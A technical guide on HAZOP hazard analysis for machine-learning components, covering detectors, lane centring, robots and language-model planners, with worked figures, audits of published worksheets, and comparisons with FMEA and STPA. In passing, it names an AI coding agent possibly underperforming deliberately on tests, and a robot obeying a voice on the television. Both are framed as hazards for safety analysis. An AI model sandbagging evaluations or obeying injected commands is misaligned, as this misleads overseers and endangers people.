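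The guideword MORE would exactly describe the overconfident score if the team had listed confidence as a parameter. Molloy and McDermid's worksheets for lane centring and cruise control have ten parameters between them, none of which is confidence. Adding a guideword would not make up for the missing parameter.

Confidence also needs an unusual design intent, because a single score has no true value to compare it with. The detected object either is a pedestrian or is not, so the team can only judge scores in groups. Suppose 1,000 detections have scores of about 0.9. Of these, 950 are of familiar objects, and 874 of those detections are correct. The other 50 are of unfamiliar objects, such as people in carnival costumes, and only 25 are correct. In total 899 detections are correct, so the score of 0.9 looks right even though the detector is wrong half the time on unfamiliar objects.

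A suitable intent could require the share of correct detections to be within 5 percentage points of the score for each group of inputs, including groups that differ from the training data. This would give MORE CONFIDENCE a definite meaning that testers can measure.

### More words or fewer

A longer list of guidewords covers more kinds of failure but takes longer to work through. Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring study has six parameters and three driving situations, so one more guideword adds up to 18 combinations. At two minutes each, a team of six would need another 36 minutes, or 3.6 person-hours.

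*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives figures from three robot projects. HAZOP-UML applies the classic guidewords to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. One analyst did most of each study, and experts checked the results. The totals below combine two types of diagram.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations with a meaning | Deviations with a recommendation | Hazards |
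|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot arm for workshops | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| Walking aid for patients | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Mobile robot for moving parts in a factory | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month. If half a person-month is 80 hours, the analyst in the largest study spent less than two minutes on each deviation. The share of deviations with a meaning ranged from 45% for the robot arm to 6% for the factory robot, even though the analysts used the same lists of guidewords. The factory robot study still found the most hazards, so having many deviations without a meaning does not mean that the list was too long.

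The guidewords also varied in how often they produced a meaningful deviation. For the conditions that had to hold before, during or after the robot arm's tasks, OTHER THAN did so in all 95 attempts and LATE in only 3 of 39. Leaving out PART OF, EARLY and LATE would have avoided 40% of the attempts but missed 12% of the meaningful deviations. Guiochet does not report whether any of those missed deviations led to a hazard that no other guideword had found, which the team would need to know to decide whether leaving the three out was worthwhile.

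In the analysis of the walking aid, a fall caused by the robot came up 98 times once a third type of diagram was included. The 98 entries took time to merge but did no other harm. Only one combination revealed that the robot could get in the way of medical staff, a hazard that an earlier workshop without guidewords had missed. If the analyst had left out that combination, the hazard might have stayed hidden.

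Duplicates can help, because they give the team a second chance to notice a problem, but they also make meetings more tiring. A sensible compromise is to have one or two analysts work through a long list in advance, so that the whole team discusses only the combinations the analysts found meaningful or could not settle.

### Components built on language models

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) includes HAZOP in its discussion of more than 100 strategies for managing the risks of systems that use language models. It describes HAZOP as a way of prompting analysts to think of what could go wrong, but does not adapt HAZOP's guidewords.

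In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest six guidewords: NO, PARTIAL, WRONG LEVEL, DEFERRED, ASSUMED and AS-IF. In their example, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. The guidewords help to test whether the person making the decision understands the system. That person has 90 minutes, without automated help, to apply the words to the system and find objections that nobody has recorded. To pass, they must find at least two that an expert judges new and credible.

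The questions in the next table are illustrative, while the problems come from the RobotCorp case.

| Guideword | Question | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| NO | What has no evidence? | The decision-maker has no direct measurement of how well the oversight controls work |
| PARTIAL | What is only partly covered? | Nobody has listed everything the agent might do |
| WRONG LEVEL | Which limit belongs to another situation? | The AI developer's safety case seems to concern harm above $1 billion, but RobotCorp's limit is $10 million |
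| DEFERRED | What could go wrong later? | Faulty code causes an injury years after the robot's delivery |
| ASSUMED | What has nobody checked? | Reviewers stay careful when they have too much code to read |
| AS-IF | Which simplification might be false? | A test result counts as the agent's full ability, although the agent may have underperformed deliberately |

Barrett and colleagues designed this test but had not yet run it, so there is no evidence that the six words help a person find more objections than they would without them. The words also apply to people's understanding of a system, and a team studying a language model's output still needs other guidewords.

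The classic guidewords can be used to identify many of the ways a machine-learning component might deviate from its intended behaviour. Suppose a household robot uses a language model to turn "take the soup to the table" into a list of steps. Under PART OF, the model leaves out switching off the hob. Under AS WELL AS, it adds a step nobody asked for, and under OTHER THAN, it chooses a pan of hot oil instead of the soup. If the source of the instruction is a parameter, OTHER THAN also covers the robot obeying a voice on the television.

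The guideword INTERMITTENT is useful because a language model may give different answers to the same instruction. If one plan in 100 is unsafe, 40 independent trials have a 67% chance of producing only safe plans. As in the test with wheelchair users, it takes 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe plan.

Guidewords work less well when users can ask for almost anything, because the team cannot write an intent for every request. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the physical attributes of the things involved. In one example, a robot carries hot soup while a child is playing. The child moves unpredictably and the soup needs smooth handling. Combining these attributes reveals a hazard in which the robot stops suddenly to avoid the child, and the soup spills and scalds the child. A search for deviations could easily miss this hazard because the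 emergency stop worked as intended.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to expand 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazardous ones. Human judges and another language model preferred the results to those of two simpler prompting methods. Neither simpler method used guidewords, so the comparison doesn't show whether using attributes finds more hazards than using guidewords.

Where a model gives commands, STPA's types of unsafe control action are another option. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts a software agent as a possible controller, alongside people and teams. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model carries out STPA. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. A HAZOP worksheet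 could use the same rule for guidewords and parameters. Any skipped combination would then be noticed, though the team could still choose the wrong guidewords.

### A rule for choosing and adding words

None of these studies compares several guideword sets on the same learned component, so the choice depends mainly on how well the guidewords fit the node.

| Node | Start with | Then add |
|---|---|---|
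| A simple signal or message | SHARD | A word for frozen values |
| The world model | Molloy and McDermid's ten words | Confidence as a parameter |
| Planning | The York planning words | EARLY and LATE |
| Commands to brakes, motors or software tools | SHARD | The question whether a correct command could cause harm |
| Data, labels and settings | The classic words with their standard meanings | INSUFFICIENT, and the question whether somebody could cause the deviation on purpose |
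| A language model's output | The classic words | INTERMITTENT, and the source of the instruction as a parameter |

The team should add a guideword only when somebody can describe a realistic failure that the current list would miss. It should first check whether a new parameter would solve the problem, as it does for the overconfident score. Adding "class" as a parameter does not remove the need for INTERMITTENT, because it prompts the team to consider a wrong class but not one that keeps changing.

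A new guideword needs a one-sentence definition, an example, and a rule that separates it from the nearest existing guideword. Before the study begins, two people should try it separately on the same node. If they record quite different failures under it, the team should rewrite the definition or drop the word.

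## Running the study and judging whether it is good enough

The value of a study depends on the people who apply the guidewords and the records they leave. A reviewer who was not at the meetings can judge the study only by those records.

### Who should attend

A HAZOP of a chemical plant brings together the engineers who designed the plant and the manager who will run it. For a learned component, the people who collected and labelled the images were also designers. If a labeller leaves scooter riders unmarked, that changes what the detector learns, and nobody else may know.

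A team for the pedestrian detector could consist of an independent chairperson, a minute-taker and the six people below. The list is illustrative.

| Person | What they can tell the team |
|---|---|
| Engineer who trained the model | Which errors appeared in testing, and which remedies failed |
| Planner of the data collection | Which streets, seasons and hours the camera crews left out |
| Experienced labeller | How labellers treat cases that the written rules do not cover |
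| Camera engineer | How dirt, vibration and exposure change the image |
| Engineer for tracking and braking | What the car does after each kind of wrong report |
| Test driver or remote operator | How the system behaves on real roads |

The labeller on the team should be someone who does the labelling, because a manager may know only the written rules. If an outside company labelled the images, the team can invite one of its supervisors and ask in advance for examples that labellers disagreed on. A security specialist could join the sessions on data to consider whether somebody could cause a deviation on purpose. At least one member needs the authority to pay for more data, since many of the actions will require more data.

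Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, standards expertise, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. He argues that no single professional is strongest in all five, which is a reason for such a mixed team. In his example, a humanoid robot's unexpected arm movement has low severity in a supervised factory cell, high severity in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical severity in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. The team therefore needs someone who knows where people will use the robot.

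### Sessions and records

The half-day session limit for chemical plants is a sensible starting point for learned components too. Suppose a study of one node has 60 combinations of parameter and guideword, of which 26 need a full row. At ten minutes for each row and one minute for each of the other 34, the team needs about five hours, which is two half-day sessions, or 39 person-hours for eight people. A whole driving system has many such nodes. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports* (2025) puts the time for a typical chemical process at one to eight weeks.

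Besides a block diagram, the team studying the detector should have its written intent, the labelling rules, the number of images of each group, and a set of images that includes known failures.

Molloy and McDermid's method has nine columns: function, parameter, guideword, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. These describe the deviation well but don't identify the model or data the team was discussing, so a learned component needs a few more fields.

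| Extra field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Detector 4.2; training data of May 2026; labelling rules 7 |
| Evidence | Test on 299 wheelchair users, with no misses |
| Origin of the row | Team discussion, checklist or language model |
| Owner and date | Data collection lead, 1 December |
| Reason for a blank | Reporting lane markings sooner does not change the steering |

Aoanan (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP)*, analysed how industry carries out the method and found that the study documents often do not show how a team reached its results. In his version, HAZOP+, analysts record which failures each function creates and which it passes on from other functions, then trace each failure to the requirement it breaks. He compared HAZOP+ with a traditional study of a lane-keeping feature, but because he developed the method himself, the comparison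 doesn't show whether other analysts would benefit from it.

### Changes that reopen the study

Aoanan notes that any change in the design basis can call for another HAZOP. For a learned component, the design basis includes the data. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, recommends version control for the data and the algorithm's development as well as for hardware and software.

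If each row lists the versions it depends on, the team can reopen a study without starting again, because they can find the rows that a change affects.

| Change | What the team should re-examine |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data | Rows whose test results have become worse for any group |
| New training data | Rows on data and labels, then the same rows as for retraining |
| New labelling rules | The intent, all rows on labels, and every test that used the old labels |
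| New operating conditions, such as driving at night | The intent, the scenarios and all rows for the world model |
| A different camera or mounting position | Rows on the camera, timing and training data |
| A change to tracking or braking | The consequences and tolerances in the detector's rows |
| An incident that no row describes | The missing row, and similar combinations at other nodes |

Retraining is the easiest of these changes to underestimate. Suppose it reduces the detector's overall miss rate from 2% to 1.5%, but the number of missed wheelchair users rises from none to four out of 299. A team that looked only at the overall rate would see no reason to reopen the study. Molloy and McDermid point out that over-the-air updates can change a car's behaviour overnight, so the review has to happen before drivers receive the update.

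The detector's surroundings can also change, so the study needs a review date even if nobody plans any retraining.

### Auditing the lane-centring worksheets

A reviewer can begin by counting the pairs of parameters and guidewords that have no worksheet entry. Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring study has six parameters and ten guidewords, which give 60 pairs. Its worksheets contain entries for 26 of them, leaving 34 blank.

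| Parameter | Guidewords with an entry | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | NO, AS WELL AS, PART OF, OTHER THAN, INTERMITTENT | 5 |
| Lane markings | NO, MORE, LESS, OTHER THAN, INTERMITTENT | 5 |
| Position in the lane | NO, OTHER THAN, INTERMITTENT | 3 |
| Orientation | NO, OTHER THAN, INTERMITTENT | 3 |
| Current curvature | NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE, INTERMITTENT | 5 |
| Curvature ahead | NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE, INTERMITTENT | 5 |

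EARLY and LATE appear under none of the parameters, which accounts for 12 of the 34 blanks.

A blank in a worksheet is not necessarily a mistake. Molloy and McDermid present a partial analysis as an illustration, and they expect analysts to skip guidewords that repeat an earlier result. They say the likelihood of EARLY and LATE depends on the physics of the sensor, and they use both words elsewhere for collision warnings and emergency braking. But they don't explain any particular blank in the lane-centring worksheets, so a reader can't tell whether they considered a combination and rejected it or never considered it.

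Here is how a reviewer might judge five of the blanks.

| Parameter and guideword | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Lane markings, AS WELL AS | Repeats MORE, which already covers extra markings |
| Drivable area, REVERSE | Has no clear meaning beyond OTHER THAN |
| Lane markings, EARLY | Harmless, because the car has more time to use the report |
| Position in the lane, REVERSE | A row is missing |
| Current curvature, LATE | A row is missing |

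In the first missing row, the car is 30 centimetres left of the centre of its lane, but the camera system reports it as 30 centimetres right. The car steers left to correct this and moves further from the centre. The existing OTHER THAN row covers wrong positions in general but does not mention a correction that increases the error. That case needs its own requirement, such as checking that the reported position moves in the direction the car is steering.

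For the other missing row, suppose the camera system reports the start of a bend half a second late, and the bend requires a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². By then, the car is 25 centimetres outside its line and drifting outwards at 1 metre per second. If it started with 85 centimetres of clearance on each side, it reaches the lane marking 0.6 seconds later unless the software corrects its position.

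A reviewer should therefore ask for a reason for every blank. The reason might be that the combination has no meaning, repeats a named row, cannot cause harm, or belongs to another study. It must be specific enough for somebody to disagree with, so "not applicable" is not sufficient. If there are too many blanks to check, the reviewer can check a random sample. If two out of ten sampled blanks should have listed a realistic failure, then probably about seven of the 34 should have.

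The filled rows need checking too. The causes include environmental factors in 14 of the 26 entries, but in none of the ten on curvature. Snow that hides the lane markings would also make it hard to measure the curvature, so those ten lists of causes are incomplete. In the row for REVERSE and the curvature ahead, the hazard column contains the description of the deviation, and the hazard is missing.

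### Evidence from controlled experiments

An audit can show that a worksheet is incomplete, but not whether guidewords helped the team find more than it would have without them. *HAZOP-based identification of events in use cases* (Jurkiewicz, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that tested this. A use case is a step-by-step description of how someone uses a system, such as a candidate applying for a university place. An event is anything that interrupts the normal steps, such as an expired credit card.

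The researchers removed all the events from a specification with 33 use cases and 156 steps. They gave participants an hour to find as many events as they could. Half the participants worked in any way they liked, while the others applied the eleven classic guidewords to three parameters: input and output data, stored data, and time. The first experiment had 18 students, and the second had 82 professionals, but the researchers excluded 18 of the professionals because their work was incomplete.

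| Group | People | Average share of events found | Average steps per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without guidewords | 9 | 17% | 2.23 |
| Students with guidewords | 9 | 26% | 0.64 |
| Professionals without guidewords | 32 | 15% | 1.77 |
| Professionals with guidewords | 32 | 19% | 1.04 |

The share covers only the steps each participant reached. Guidewords increased the share in both experiments, and both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.03 for the students and 0.02 for the professionals). The effect was large for the students and medium for the professionals.

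Guidewords made the search more thorough but much slower. Multiplying each participant's share by their speed gives a rough measure of how many events they found in the hour, if events are spread evenly over the steps. By this measure, the students with guidewords found about 65% fewer events than those without, and the professionals found about 30% fewer. Guidewords therefore suit a component where missing a hazard would be far worse than spending an extra day on the work. The participants were new to the method and might have become faster with practice.

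Even with guidewords, an average participant missed about three quarters or more of the events. The true share was probably higher, because Jurkiewicz and colleagues could count only events that at least one participant had found. The participants worked alone, whereas a HAZOP normally uses a team. If five people each found 19% of the events independently, and every event were equally easy to find, they would find 65% between them. A real team would find fewer, because most people notice the same obvious events.

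The guideword NO led to 47.5% of the accepted events, LESS to 12.1% and AS WELL AS to 0.4%. NO was first on the list, which may have increased its share. Jurkiewicz and colleagues suggest merging some similar guidewords, but they warn that the pattern could differ in another field.

A team studying a learned component should be especially careful with these percentages because the researchers excluded internal failures, timeouts, and events that the system could not detect and so could not respond to, such as displaying the wrong form. The excluded events include some of the most important deviations for a pedestrian detector, since a car that misses a pedestrian usually has no sign that it has done so. LATE produced only 1.9% of the accepted events but 7.2% of the detectable events that the researchers excluded for other reasons.

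The specification contained no learned component. Molloy and McDermid, Qi and colleagues, and Zendel and colleagues studied learned components, but none of them compared people who used guidewords with people who did not. Molloy and McDermid consider the objection that competent designers would catch such problems anyway. They answer that similar malfunctions have reached cars on the road. This shows that existing practice misses some problems, but not that a HAZOP would have found them.

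A better test would give two groups of engineers the same detector, with known faults in its data, labels and timing, and count the faults each group found. If guidewords had the same medium-sized effect as they did for the professionals, the experiment would need about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Language models as assistants

A language model can fill in a worksheet in minutes, so teams may want to use one for the slow part of the work. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares worksheets produced by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini with one that experts had prepared. All four models received the same drawing of a chemical process and the same instructions.

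All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so similarity is a poor measure of quality. Gemini produced the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37% of them were valid, an expert would have to find and reject more than 21 per worksheet.

The models' safeguards were mostly procedures. In the refinery example, a procedure might be for an operator to inspect the pump regularly, whereas the team's sensor shuts off the gas when the oil stops flowing. Llama's worksheets cost about one cent each, so nearly all the cost of using them comes from checking them. Newer models than those in the study may produce a higher share of valid scenarios.

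Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried several prompting techniques on a portable system for producing water and asked experts to review the results. They see a role for language models in the early stages of a study, with caution. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* used ChatGPT to carry out STPA for automatic emergency braking and for managing electricity demand. The results could be inadequate without human intervention, but ChatGPT had the potential to outperform human experts when the process was carefully designed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another whole-system method alone, and found weaknesses in their analyses.

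Siddique is more worried about the effect on the people who read the model's draft. He describes four ways in which it can narrow what they notice:

- They look for hazards that fit the model's categories and find it harder to think of others.
- They spend most of their effort checking what is there. He estimates 60% to 70%.
- They doubt a hazard they have found themselves if the model did not list it.
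- Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and allow less time for the analysis.

He argues that these four effects multiply. If each left an engineer 80% as effective as before, together they would leave the engineer 41% as effective.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and an engineer working alone finds 60 while a language model finds 40. If they work separately and their results are independent, they find 76 between them. Now suppose the engineer reads the model's draft first, and their chance of finding any hazard the model missed falls from 60% to 25%. Together they find 55, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. They find more than the engineer alone only if that chance stays above one third.

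Siddique's argument is theoretical, his 60% to 70% is an estimate, and nobody has measured these percentages for a HAZOP team. He supports the argument with research on automation and a field experiment on 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Consulting tasks differ from hazard analysis, but the risk is plausible enough to influence the order of work.

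The team should therefore complete its own rows before asking a model what is missing. Siddique describes this arrangement and another in which people and the model work separately until a lead analyst combines their results. The second better protects people's thinking from the model's influence but takes more effort. In either case, the worksheet should identify which rows came from the model and record the model's version and the prompt, so that reviewers can check whether the team added anything of its own.

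### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

The three methods start from different places. For a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, their first entries might look like this.

| Method | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A deviation at a node | The detector reports the pedestrian LATE |
| FMEA | A way in which a part can fail | The lens heater fails and the lens mists over |
| STPA | An unsafe control action | The planner does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path |

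STPA's clearest advantage is in finding hazards that arise from interactions. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, STPA is based on the idea that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, even though each component works as designed. Someone studying one node at a time could miss these problems, such as the effect of the one-second braking delay in the Tempe crash.

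Supporters of HAZOP can point to the refinery study, which found an interaction between the stopped pump and the temperature controller. HAZOP can find such interactions if the team follows the consequences beyond the node. Molloy and McDermid think that a method based on flows suits perception, which processes information, while STPA has merit for the vehicle as a whole. They report that STPA has limitations when a driver and a car share control, but that analysts can extend it to address these limitations. An STPA analyst could add that STPA already considers a wrong world model as a possible cause of an unsafe command.

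FMEA is weakest where nothing has failed, because each of its rows begins with a failure. Its supporters can reply that a "failure" need not be a broken part. Torc and Carter's group have both applied it to developing learned models, where a row can begin with a faulty training step or a gap in the data. FMEA also suits the camera and other hardware, whose failures engineers know well. Molloy and McDermid value it for showing that the finished design's failures are no worse than earlier analyses assumed.

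None of the three methods deals with common causes automatically. The lane-centring worksheets list a faulty camera as a cause in 22 of the 26 entries, and wrong interpretation of its data as a cause in all 26. One fault could therefore produce many deviations at once, but each row describes only one deviation. Molloy and McDermid accept that such systems may have many common-mode failures and leave them for further study. FMEA has an advantage because a single row for camera failure can list everything the car loses. A HAZOP team can get a similar view by sorting its finished rows by cause. In either method, a cause shared by two different sensors, such as heavy rain, needs a separate search.

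The effort of HAZOP and STPA is hard to compare, partly because the published figures come from different systems. For a lane-centring controller with two control actions, steering and setting the speed, STPA gives only eight combinations, because there are four types of unsafe action. The HAZOP of the same feature has 60. But the STPA analysts still have to build a model of the control structure and work out how each unsafe action could arise. The language-model tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes language models partly to manage the large amount of material STPA generates.

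A team can reasonably use STPA for the vehicle's control decisions, HAZOP for the world model and the data, and FMEA for the hardware. If it has time for only one method, it should choose the one that covers the part of the system it understands least.

### Standards for learned components

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. An insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or performance, and a triggering condition is something in a driving scenario that turns that weakness into dangerous behaviour. A HAZOP row can identify both. If the detector misses pedestrians in fog because the training data contain too little fog, its poor performance in fog is the insufficiency and fog is the triggering condition. The team should record them separately, because developers cannot tell from "fog" alone what they need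 to change. The standard also calls for testing, so a completed worksheet is only part of the evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI and functional safety in general. Siddique notes that Annex C of Part 1 of TS 22440 addresses the qualification of AI tools, which matters to a team that uses a language model as an assistant. He objects that the annex does not cover how a tool's output affects the way its readers think. In his view, an organisation should assess the whole way of working, because the same tool can improve one analysis and spoil another.

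A team that offers its HAZOP as evidence under any of these documents should link each relevant row to the clause it supports. A general statement that the team used guidewords would not let an assessor check anything.

The IET found in 2024 that there were no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. It also noted that AI methods differ greatly from the methods conventional safety standards recommend, so developers need other arguments to show that a system is safe. Where no accepted code of practice exists, they can argue from first principles, but the IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe. In such an argument, the team's reasons for leaving rows blank matter as much as the rows it filled in, because an assessor has to judge what the team decided to leave out.
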